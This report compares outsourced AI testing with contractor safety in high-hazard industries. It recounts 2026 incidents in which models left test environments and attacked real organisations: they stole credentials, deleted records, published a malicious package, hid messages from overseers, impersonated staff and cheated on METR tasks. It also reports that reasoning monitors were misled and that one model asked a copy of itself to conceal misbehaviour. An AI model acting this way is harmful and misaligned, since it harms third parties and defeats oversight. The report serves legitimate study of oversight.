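# Outsourced AI evaluation and monitoring, judged by contractor safety in high-hazard industries

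## What is outsourced, and why accident records are used to judge it

AI developers, the companies that build AI models and decide whether to release them, outsource part of their safety work. Some outside organisations test a new model for dangerous abilities before its public release. Others attack its safeguards or examine the systems the developer uses to monitor its use. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it has used external testers since the launch of GPT-4. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

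Oil companies, railways, airlines and nuclear sites made a similar choice decades ago. In those industries, the operator is the company that owns the plant, network or aircraft fleet, and with it the hazard. A contractor is an outside firm, or a member of its staff, doing work that the operator or AI developer would otherwise do itself. Contracted work in those industries has sometimes ended in deaths, which governments have counted and investigated. AI testing has no record that long, so the older record is worth reading for lessons about outsourced AI testing.

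### Evaluation, red-teaming and monitoring

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Irregular, a commercial firm that tests models for security risks, describes an example in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database without permission. Irregular's engineers built a simulated company network, gave the model a target name and some internal addresses, and left it to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data, and avoid detection. The computers and network in which such a test runs are called the evaluation environment, and testers normally seal them off from the outside world. A single run is weak evidence, so the firm typically runs thousands of simulations on the new model and on at least one baseline model, usually within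 48 to 72 hours.

Other evaluations measure general ability. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates the most capable models, tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and the tasks were too easy to show the limits of its ability. METR still concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied on past trends and a little extra evidence from Anthropic to reach that conclusion.

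Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail, in order to find weaknesses. If a model refuses to discuss how to make a toxic compound, a chemist on the red team might ask again with the compound written in an unfamiliar notation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives this as an example of a method that requires specialist knowledge. Another method is to weaken the model's refusals gradually over a long conversation.

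Deployment monitoring means watching a model in use for misuse or misbehaviour, and acting on the results. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) credited OpenAI with extensively monitoring how its models behaved inside the company. The incidents OpenAI shared included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. For a public product, monitoring also covers customers, so someone has to notice when an account is using the model to prepare an attack, and close that account.

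Until recently, outsiders often evaluated only the final checkpoint, the last saved version of a model, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The time allowed has been shrinking, and some testers interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) had days where they once had weeks. Apollo Research, itself an evaluation organisation, wants outside testing to start during training, because a model can do harm inside the company long before any customer sees it. Red-teaming of safeguards can't start until the safeguards exist, so it comes shortly before release, and it can continue on the released system. Monitoring should begin when the developer's own staff first use the model, and it lasts as long as the model is in use.

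### Who the outsiders are

Commercial testing firms have developers as their customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired Irregular, as Holmes reported in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models*. In *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, Irregular reports $80 million in funding, millions of dollars in annual revenue and a small team. Several of the largest developers therefore depend on the same small team for some of their security testing. This mattered in 2026, when a fault in one Irregular test let several customers' models attack a real company's systems. Large consultancies are entering the market too. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business will evaluate and red-team Anthropic's models, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years.

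Beth Barnes, who founded the non-profit assessor METR, left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she believed a neutral third party should be developing evaluations, TIME reported. METR says it takes no money from the leading developers, according to Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026). It does depend on them for access. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers against treating the work as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that drew on non-public information.

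Governments also have their own institutes for testing AI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements between the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements, signed in May 2026, provide for testing before and after release, and developers may hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The British counterpart, AISI, regards an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and weaknesses, and considers the science too young to certify that a system is safe.

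Agency staff are the least visible group. Staffing and data-labelling firms supply people who write hostile prompts or grade a model's outputs, following the developer's instructions and using the developer's tools. The developer buys hours of work from these firms, whereas Irregular or METR also provides a method and people who understand why it was designed that way.

Embedded evaluators are a newer form. They work inside the developer with something like an employee's access, and come from both non-profits and companies. Anthropic has admitted a METR team on these terms. OpenAI has named four organisations for its first phase, with pilots lasting from six weeks (Transluce) to four months (Apollo Research). Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that OpenAI's version fell well short of employee-like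 access, because assessors could not see internal messages and were restricted in which staff they could talk to.

### Buying in a function, and submitting to a check

People tend to call all of this "third-party testing", but the term covers two different arrangements. In one, the developer pays an outsider to do work that the developer is responsible for. In the other, it lets an outsider check its claims.

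The Frontier Model Forum calls the first transaction "supplementation", in which outsiders extend the developer's internal assessment when the developer lacks the expertise or staff. It divides checking into two kinds. In a "confirmation" assessment, the outsider examines the developer's own tests, perhaps by re-running them or by asking whether they measure what they are supposed to measure. In a "robustness" assessment, the outsider chooses its own methods to test the same safety claim.

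OpenAI's published examples of third-party assessment include both checks on its work and purchases of expertise. When it released its open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, it ran its own experiments on how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It then asked outside assessors to criticise the methods and results, and changed the procedure in response, so the assessors were checking its work. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, it invited subject-matter experts to try their own biological scenarios on a model that refuses nothing, and to score how much the answers would help a novice. Those scores went into OpenAI's own assessment of the models, which looks much more like buying in expertise.

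A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask what the developer would lack if the outsider left tomorrow. If it could no longer find out whether its model helps with cyberattacks, it has outsourced that function. If it would have its own answer and nobody to challenge it, it has lost an independent assessor, meaning an outside body whose task is to check the developer's claims, whether or not the developer pays for the work. (An operator can have an independent assessor in the same sense.)

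The difference between a bought-in function and a check affects how to judge a contract's features. Staff turnover is bad for a bought-in function, which depends on people who remember last year's tests, but it may be good for a check, because newcomers are not committed to earlier judgements. Many contracts combine the two. OpenAI's standard terms call the assessor a "Supplier" and class the assessor's work product as confidential information, which is how a company usually treats a vendor. Anthropic describes Accenture's work as independent evaluation, although the listed tasks overlap heavily with those of an internal safety team. Anthropic adds that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". Other industries have evidence on whether responsibility stays with the company in practice when the work is outsourced.

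### The worry and the case against it

The worry is that short engagements and changing staff leave the developer knowing less than if it had done the work itself, and leave nobody clearly answerable when something goes wrong. The first concern is about institutional memory, which is what an organisation knows from past work and can still use, whether in its records, routines or people. A developer could receive every report on time and still lose the knowledge of why a test was designed as it was, which odd results the testers explained away, and which shortcuts they took under deadline. After a few engagements, it might no longer be what British nuclear regulators call an intelligent customer, an organisation that knows enough to specify, supervise and judge the work it buys.

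In AI, though, the more obvious gap in knowledge runs the other way, because the developer trained the model and will nearly always know more about it than an outside evaluator does. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands itself. But the developer may not know how the contractor configured the test environment, what the logs contain, or how the graders treated doubtful cases. Such details can change a result greatly, as they did when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating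 counted as failure and over 270 hours, far outside the range METR considers reliable, when it counted as success. METR published both figures but did not trust either. A customer who received only one of them from a less candid supplier would have no way to tell how unreliable it was.

This worry can be tested in other industries. If it is right, contracted work should go wrong more often than comparable in-house work, and investigators should find that people on one side of a contract knew about a danger that people on the other side did not. Companies that outsourced heavily should be poor judges of what they were buying, and after an accident the parties should be able to plausibly blame each other. The worry is weaker than it sounds if contractors do as well as employees at the same jobs, or if haste and poor management contribute to the failures as much as contracting does.

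The opposing claim is that outsiders bring skill, variety and independence that a developer cannot easily develop in-house. The argument from skill is the easiest to accept, because biosecurity specialists and experienced offensive hackers are scarce, some of the relevant knowledge is classified, and few companies can keep a standing team for every danger. Variety matters because a team that designs its own tests tends to repeat its own assumptions. METR's long software tasks and Apollo Research's tests for scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its overseers, came out of different research traditions, and agreement between different methods is stronger evidence than the same result from one method run twice. Independence protects against a company's wish to hear good news, but it is the most disputed of the three benefits because developers choose their evaluators. Reuters' *Behind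 AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) revealed that developers have also sought significant control over what evaluators publish.

Under the same contract, a developer might learn things from an outside specialist that it would never have found alone, yet understand its own tests less well each year. Developers also keep internal teams, and the Frontier Model Forum insists that outside assessment complements their work rather than replacing it. How much knowledge the company loses therefore depends on how much of the work those teams still do.

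### What accident records can and cannot show

High-hazard industries have contracted out dangerous and safety-critical work for decades, across thousands of sites and under many kinds of contract. They also record deaths, commonly as a fatal accident rate (FAR), which is the number of deaths per 100 million hours worked, or roughly the combined working lives of a thousand people. Because the rate is based on hours worked, it allows comparison between workforces of different sizes.

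Public inquiry reports show who knew what, and when, which accident counts leave out. After a major accident, investigators with legal powers can read the contracts and emails and question people under oath. In the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, which killed eleven people, BP operated the well, Transocean owned the rig and Halliburton had cemented the well. At Hatfield, England, in 2000, four people died when a rail maintained by contractors broke under an express train. No investigation in AI has yet matched the depth of these.

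The same industries have had time to try remedies. One is the permit to work, a written authorisation to do a particular job on particular equipment under set precautions. Another is the safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. AI developers have already borrowed safety cases, and the Frontier Model Forum includes reviewing them among the jobs an outsider can do.

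The comparison is weakest for injuries, where the data are best. Injury figures count harm to workers, and contractors often get the more dangerous jobs. A scaffolder is more likely to die at work than an office-based engineer, whoever employs them, so a higher death rate among contractors may reflect the jobs rather than the contracts. A more fundamental problem is that evaluators produce information, so their carelessness doesn't injure them. Any harm falls on strangers months later, perhaps without anyone tracing it back to the test.

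Two other differences limit the comparison. A cracked rail stays the same under inspection, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result, so an AI evaluator can follow every procedure and still get a misleading result. The legal setting also differs. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, takes the resident inspectors at nuclear power stations as the model for embedded evaluators. In the United States those inspectors work for the regulator, and the plant's owner cannot refuse them. AI developers grant access voluntarily, and evaluators "have to stay on their good side", as Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios.

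The better parallels to AI evaluation and monitoring are jobs in which people assess a hazard or watch for one. A contractor who inspects track or maintains aircraft states that it is fit for use, and the operator relies on that statement without repeating the work. A consultant who writes a plant's safety assessment may come to understand the plant's dangers better than its owner does. Financial auditors check the claims of the company that pays them, and researchers have measured what happens when the auditor changes. Contract guards at nuclear and military sites are the nearest match for deployment monitoring, because they too spend most shifts watching for something that does not happen. Most of the accident statistics come from construction and drilling crews, but they bear on AI testing only indirectly, as a sign of how well companies manage people they do not employ.

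## The 2026 test failures at a contractor shared by four AI companies

Between January and July 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into the computer systems of real organisations during security tests built by Irregular, a commercial testing firm used by all four companies. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but the evaluation environments were connected to the internet, and for about six months nobody at Irregular or the four developers noticed. Several of the companies involved have described the failure in some detail.

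This is the kind of accident you would expect if outsourcing leaves a developer ignorant of how its own tests work. But OpenAI and AISI, the British government's testing institute, had comparable accidents that same summer in environments they ran themselves, so the Irregular case should be compared with theirs before it is treated as evidence against using contractors.

### What happened in the tests

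Anthropic and OpenAI both describe the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and must break into another machine on the network to retrieve hidden information. Anthropic runs such tests without the misuse filters that protect its public models because it wants to measure what the underlying model can do. The company acknowledges in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that this is safe only if the test environment keeps the model contained.

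Anthropic has given the fullest account of what its models did. In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, a made-up company whose name happened to match a real web domain. The model found the real company online and attacked it. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic added in September that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

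In a different test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the system was real. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

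The other developers have disclosed less. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. In early July, a pre-release version of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 accessed information and changed a website's database, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026). Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* (2026) reports that Gemini stopped when it recognised that it was in a real website.

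### How the fault came to light

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of one of its own test environments and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. This unrelated accident prompted Anthropic to check whether Claude had ever done anything similar. It began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, saw signs of internet access that day, and halted all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

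The contractor, Irregular, then notified OpenAI on 29 July, and Meta learned of its own incident only when Irregular contacted it, according to the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist. Irregular later confirmed to reporters that it had told all the relevant developers in late July. One customer's search had therefore exposed incidents at three others, at least two of which had not found the problem themselves.

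Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company had wanted to disclose quickly and relied on AI agents to search the transcripts. Staff found the missing runs in August while assembling material for METR's independent investigation. The runs contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

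Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. It first searched for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters third parties' systems during an Irregular test |
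| April | Earliest of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July |
| May | Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems |
| Early July | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 changes a real website's database |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the Hugging Face incident |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic reviews its transcripts, halts its cyber evaluations and identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and starts contacting the affected organisations |
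| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI; it also tells Meta and Google in late July |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| First week of August | Meta confirms its incident |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident; Irregular publishes a post-mortem |
| September | Anthropic discloses the January incident and revises its first account |
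| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents |

Spot checks probably would not have caught this. Anthropic's first three incidents took up six runs out of 141,006, so someone who read a random one per cent of the transcripts would have had about a 6% chance of opening one of the six. Someone who read ten per cent, over 14,000 transcripts, would still have had about a 53% chance of missing all of them. Testing whether the machines could reach the internet before the first run would have taken much less work.

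### What each party said had gone wrong

Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and said neither company had known about it. It listed several precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Nobody had properly checked every route to the internet before the tests began or monitored the logs in real time, and both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic also had not told Claude in its prompts which systems were in scope. The company said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which leaves unclear what each company had assumed about the set-up.

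Irregular's explanation focused on the fictional company name. The firm usually checks that an invented name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but this time its staff missed an obscure domain. Irregular also pointed out that the model's instructions had included the simulated target's internal addresses. That point and Anthropic's complaint about scope can both be true, because giving a model an address does not forbid it to look elsewhere.

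Irregular defended its record on detection by arguing that the incidents were rare and hard to see. They occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security tools also raise alarms about the hacking that these tests are meant to produce. Irregular argued too that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may understate how much a model could help them.

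The argument about noisy logs is good for tests that intentionally allow internet access, but much weaker here. OpenAI says these tests were meant to be isolated, so a connection to any outside address would have been a warning, whatever the model was doing with it. Searching for such connections still takes work. Anthropic's first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, though it covered far more varied material than one contractor's supposedly isolated tests.

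In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a plainer explanation at a conference in London. He said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, citing time pressure, and that Irregular had corrected the problem the same day. Models had been getting out since January, so he must have meant the day somebody found the problem. The time pressure is easy to believe, because Irregular normally delivers results in 48 to 72 hours, and the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model. If a 34-hour run began as soon as the job arrived, Irregular would have had 14 to 38 hours left to review it and write it up, alongside thousands of other runs. Developers set release schedules and agree to these turnarounds, so part of that pressure presumably came from the customers.

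In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticized Irregular's post-mortem for giving no dates, not naming the people responsible for the repairs, and offering no criteria by which outsiders could verify the improvements. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. The Record added that Irregular had not given the total number of incidents. Woodward also noted that Irregular had offered several explanations for the clash of names: staff had overlooked the domain, the domain was too obscure to find, and new domains can appear after a test has been designed. Irregular did not say which explanation applied, and its proposal to recheck names continuously would fully help only with the last.

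The Record's suggestion that Irregular had contradicted itself was less fair. The firm promised much more manual review while calling it insufficient "though still necessary", which is a reasonable position.

A more serious problem is that the post-mortem doesn't match Anthropic's report. Irregular wrote that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, and so treated the disclosures as one incident. Anthropic wrote that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. The clash of names can't explain the PyPI package, or the research model that scanned thousands of targets. The incidents had the open connection in common. Fixing only the naming procedure would have left that connection open, although Irregular says it has also added safeguards on access and monitoring.

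### Anthropic's revised account

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. By that account, Claude attacked real systems because it thought they were part of the exercise. In September the company withdrew much of this. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's written reasoning, and that wanting to disclose quickly had limited its first analysis.

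The new conclusion rested partly on an experiment with the Mythos 5 transcript. Anthropic's researchers edited the evidence in the transcript and restarted the model from points partway through the incident. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often in its reasoning but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual results from the incident, without the surrounding context, to separate copies of the model, which were much more likely to identify a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and had been reckless in pursuing its task.

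In July Anthropic had counted the research model's decision to stop by itself among the grounds for cautious optimism. When researchers reran parts of the transcript, the model continued attacking in most cases, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 was easier to influence, attacking significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. This suggests that a clearer statement of scope would have helped with that model at least.

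Anthropic still thinks none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Its revision keeps that cause and adds one that lies with the developer, since Irregular did not train the models. Anthropic's own audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Monitoring by the developer might also have failed. When Anthropic tested several of its newer monitors on the old transcripts, the live ones that block actions reliably caught the behaviour. But the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled them too.

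### Similar failures without a contractor

The Hugging Face incident happened during a test that OpenAI ran itself, in its own environment. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the environment as highly isolated, with network access limited to an internal service for installing software packages. The models got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that service, not through a connection left open by mistake. The environment was technically better defended than Irregular's, but the models that escaped from it did more damage.

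The organisational failure was at least as bad. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, during training. They were also using the package service as a message board, which they were not supposed to be able to do. An internal team noticed both in late May. In early July the models' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI's security staff opened an incident, repaired the service and let the evaluations resume. The people leading that response did not know about the message board or how much the communication between models mattered. By 8 July the models were online again, and over the following days they broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's own technical report describes several warning signs that were missed or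 not acted on.

This is very close to the failure that critics of outsourcing predict, in which some people know about a danger and others make decisions without knowing about it. Yet everybody involved worked for the same company. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face a day later. By then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, begun containing it and announced it publicly. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) cites an OpenAI conference talk, which said that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that it had already done so.

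AISI's incident is a less clean comparison, because AISI is itself an outsider to the companies whose models it tests. But it ran the environment, held the logs and had its own security team, so there was no boundary between the people who set up the test and the people who watched it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, models took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, a model invented several online identities to press the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

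AISI knew that open internet access was risky and had accepted the risk for earlier, weaker models. It admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the models to leave outside systems alone when they used the internet, and it had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran.

| Failure | Who ran the environment | Time until somebody acted | How it came to light |
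|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models in Irregular's tests | Irregular | About three months for the April activity, seven for the January incident | Anthropic searched its transcripts after a rival's disclosure |
| Meta's model in Irregular's test | Irregular | About three weeks | Irregular told Meta |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI | 54 days from the first unintended internet access, nine from the first use of Hugging Face credentials | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; an OpenAI alert followed |
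| AISI's exercise | AISI | Three days, then containment within about an hour | AISI's general security monitoring |

The table has too few cases to show that contracting slows detection, though it is consistent with that. AISI was quickest, and the tests at Irregular went unexamined for longest. But AISI's alert came from traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and such traffic is unusual from a research machine. The models in Irregular's tests had an ordinary open internet connection, and only a few of them used it to attack anyone. Some of the difference in speed is probably due to AISI's traffic looking stranger.

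The accidents also share a feature unrelated to contracts, which is that models looked for another way when they could not finish the task as intended. Opus 4.7 and the research model had trouble reaching their simulated targets. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the model to think that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of the 898 tasks in their test, and 93% of the tasks that models discussed on the message board were among those 198. Persistent models and tasks with no safe way to give up seem to be enough to cause trouble in any environment that the models can get out of, no matter who runs it.

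None of this clears Irregular of responsibility. Accidents like these can happen without a contractor, but using one may have made this accident more likely, and Anthropic itself says the misunderstanding arose between the two companies. Measuring the effect of contracting would require accident rates for in-house and contracted tests of similar difficulty, which no developer has published.

### How fully the accidents were reported

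AISI published the report that was most useful to an outsider. About a week after the alert, it named the models, counted the runs and the harmful actions, and described its own mistakes. OpenAI announced its responsibility for the Hugging Face incident a day after establishing it, then took five weeks to publish a technical report. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, released their own study of the models' behaviour on the same day as OpenAI's technical report, as Forlini (2026) described in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

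Running a test in-house doesn't guarantee candour, however. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes another incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages about their tasks and impersonated its administrator. OpenAI seems to have known about it for months before it became public.

Irregular was the least forthcoming of the organisations involved. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that early in August the firm would not tell a reporter whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected. Irregular later said that it had already told all the affected developers, including Google, by then. It also wrote that it had timed its post-mortem to follow public comments from all relevant customers, but Google did not confirm its incidents until several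 weeks afterwards.

Client confidentiality most likely explains the contractor's silence. A developer that runs its own tests can announce an accident whenever it likes, but a contractor has to consider each customer's wishes, and these customers disclosed at very different speeds. Anthropic published six days after identifying its first three incidents, OpenAI published six days after hearing from Irregular, and Google took about seven weeks. No binding rule required any of them to publish sooner. Gilead (2026), in a Hebrew commentary for Globes, argued that without such a rule the companies would keep choosing both the timing and the criteria. During those seven weeks, a count of affected developers based on public statements would have been wrong.

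### A different contractor in October

Irregular said it had fixed the fault before the end of July, and Anthropic and OpenAI both promised stricter arrangements with outside testers. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October involving another firm, Trajectory Labs. During a third-party alignment evaluation, agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, and impersonated staff, but did not access any private data.

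The incident did little harm, but it makes it harder to blame the summer's events on one careless supplier. It involved a different firm and a different kind of test, meant to examine how models behave rather than how well they can hack. It also came after three months in which every evaluator had reason to check its connections. Both firms were contractors, though, so the October events don't show whether an in-house team would have done better.

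### Four customers of one contractor

When Meta's incident became public in August, many people saw it as the third in a series of AI models going out of control. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) argued that the reports described a single point of failure. After Google's disclosure, Constantin likewise wrote that one misconfigured test environment is a story about managing a supplier. Anthropic's revised account shows that this goes too far, since the models' own behaviour was part of the problem. There is still good reason not to count the reports separately. Four companies reporting the same kind of accident would normally be strong evidence of a general problem, because each report would confirm the others, but these four all came from one firm's environments and are closer to a single observation repeated.

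An Irregular test that overstated or understated a particular ability could likewise introduce the same error into several developers' safety assessments, and their agreement would look like confirmation. No such error has come to light. But the developers failed to notice for months that their models were online, and a subtler fault in the scoring would be harder to detect.

Sharing a contractor also has advantages. Anthropic's search led to warnings for three competitors within days, and Irregular could close the gap for everyone with one repair. If each developer had built its own version of the test, there might have been four sets of mistakes for four teams to find. A firm that tests many companies' models also sees more unusual behaviour than any one developer does. Irregular made very little use of that advantage here. Its logs contained incidents involving several customers' models,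 but it connected none of them until Anthropic contacted it.

OpenAI and Anthropic were still working with Irregular in August, when Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) relayed CNBC's judgement that only a few organisations in the world can run advanced cyber tests on AI models. It named METR and Apollo Research as others. In September Omer Nevo, technology chief of the 50-person firm, told Globes that it had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. Customers may have stayed because they judged that the firm had learned from its mistakes, which would be a sensible reason. They may also have stayed because they had few alternatives, and a developer that can't easily switch contractors has little leverage when it asks for slower and more careful work.

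## Accident rates of contractors and employees compared

Developers publish no accident rates for their AI tests, but oil companies, mines and chemical plants have counted injuries and deaths among contractors and employees for decades. In the largest of these counts, contractors died 1.5 to 2 times as often as employees per hour worked. It is much harder to say whether contracting is the reason, because contractors tend to do different jobs and know the site less well, and their injuries are recorded differently.

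### Oil and gas deaths since 2007

The International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP) has collected accident data from its member companies since 1985. Members report hours, injuries and deaths separately for their own staff and for their contractors, who work about three-quarters of the hours. Reporting is voluntary, and 58 of the 71 operating companies submitted data for 2023. The table gives fatal accident rates (FAR), in deaths per 100 million hours worked. The rates up to 2015 come from IOGP's *Safety performance indicators* (2017), and the later ones come from a May 2026 draft of its latest report, IOGP (2026).

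| Year | Company FAR | Contractor FAR |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1.65 | 3.39 |
| 2008 | 2.81 | 3.20 |
| 2009 | 1.58 | 3.11 |
| 2010 | 3.17 | 2.64 |
| 2011 | 1.33 | 2.03 |
| 2012 | 1.58 | 2.59 |
| 2013 | 1.83 | 2.20 |
| 2014 | 0.53 | 1.17 |
| 2015 | 1.34 | 1.49 |
| 2016 | 0.90 | 1.97 |
| 2017 | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| 2018 | 0.31 | 1.20 |
| 2019 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 2020 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 2021 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| 2022 | 0.30 | 1.62 |
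| 2023 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 2024 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 2025 | 0.89 | 1.49 |

The contractor rate was higher in 17 of the 19 years, and a few accidents were enough to produce the two exceptions. In 2010 company employees had fewer fatal accidents per 100 million hours than contractors (1.10 against 1.86), but the employees' accidents killed almost three people each on average, compared with 1.4 for the contractors'. In 2020 only four employees and ten contractors died, and JPT's *IOGP Annual Safety Report Sees Accident Numbers Dive* reports rates of 0.56 for employees and 0.54 for contractors. One more contractor death would have made the contractor rate higher that year too.

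Both rates have fallen a long way. The overall rate dropped by more than 90% between 1985 and 2024 (JPT, 2025), and safety programmes may explain part of the drop. Per hour worked, a contractor in 2024 was less likely to die than an oil company's own employee was in any year from 2007 to 2013. Changes in which companies report may account for some of this difference, but the comparison suggests that how an industry manages its hazards can matter more than who employs the people exposed to them.

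In 2025, deaths rose from 32 to 52 while hours fell by 7%, so the overall FAR rose by 75%, from 0.77 to 1.35. In *Monthly Reflections June 2026*, IOGP's safety director, Frost (2026), puts the increase over the previous five-year average at 62%. Frost notes that five accidents killed 17 people and the other 35 each died in a separate accident, so a single disaster cannot explain the rise. The rate rose for both groups, by 77% for contractors and 56% for company employees.

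Members of the International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA), the offshore contractors' trade body, also had a bad year. Deaths among their workers rose from three to seven, and the FAR rose from 0.30 to 0.69 (IMCA, 2026). That is still below the 0.89 for the oil companies' own staff in the same year. With only seven deaths among the contractors' workers and eight among the oil companies' staff, the comparison can't show that these contractors were safer, but it does illustrate that "contractor" covers very different firms doing very different work.

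### How much one year can show

The gap looks very large in the 2016 figures, for example. Six company employees died in 667.3 million hours of work, while 44 contractors died in 2,228.3 million hours.

- Company FAR: 6 ÷ 667.3 million × 100 million = 0.90
- Contractor FAR: 44 ÷ 2,228.3 million × 100 million = 1.97
- Rate ratio: 1.97 ÷ 0.90 = 2.2

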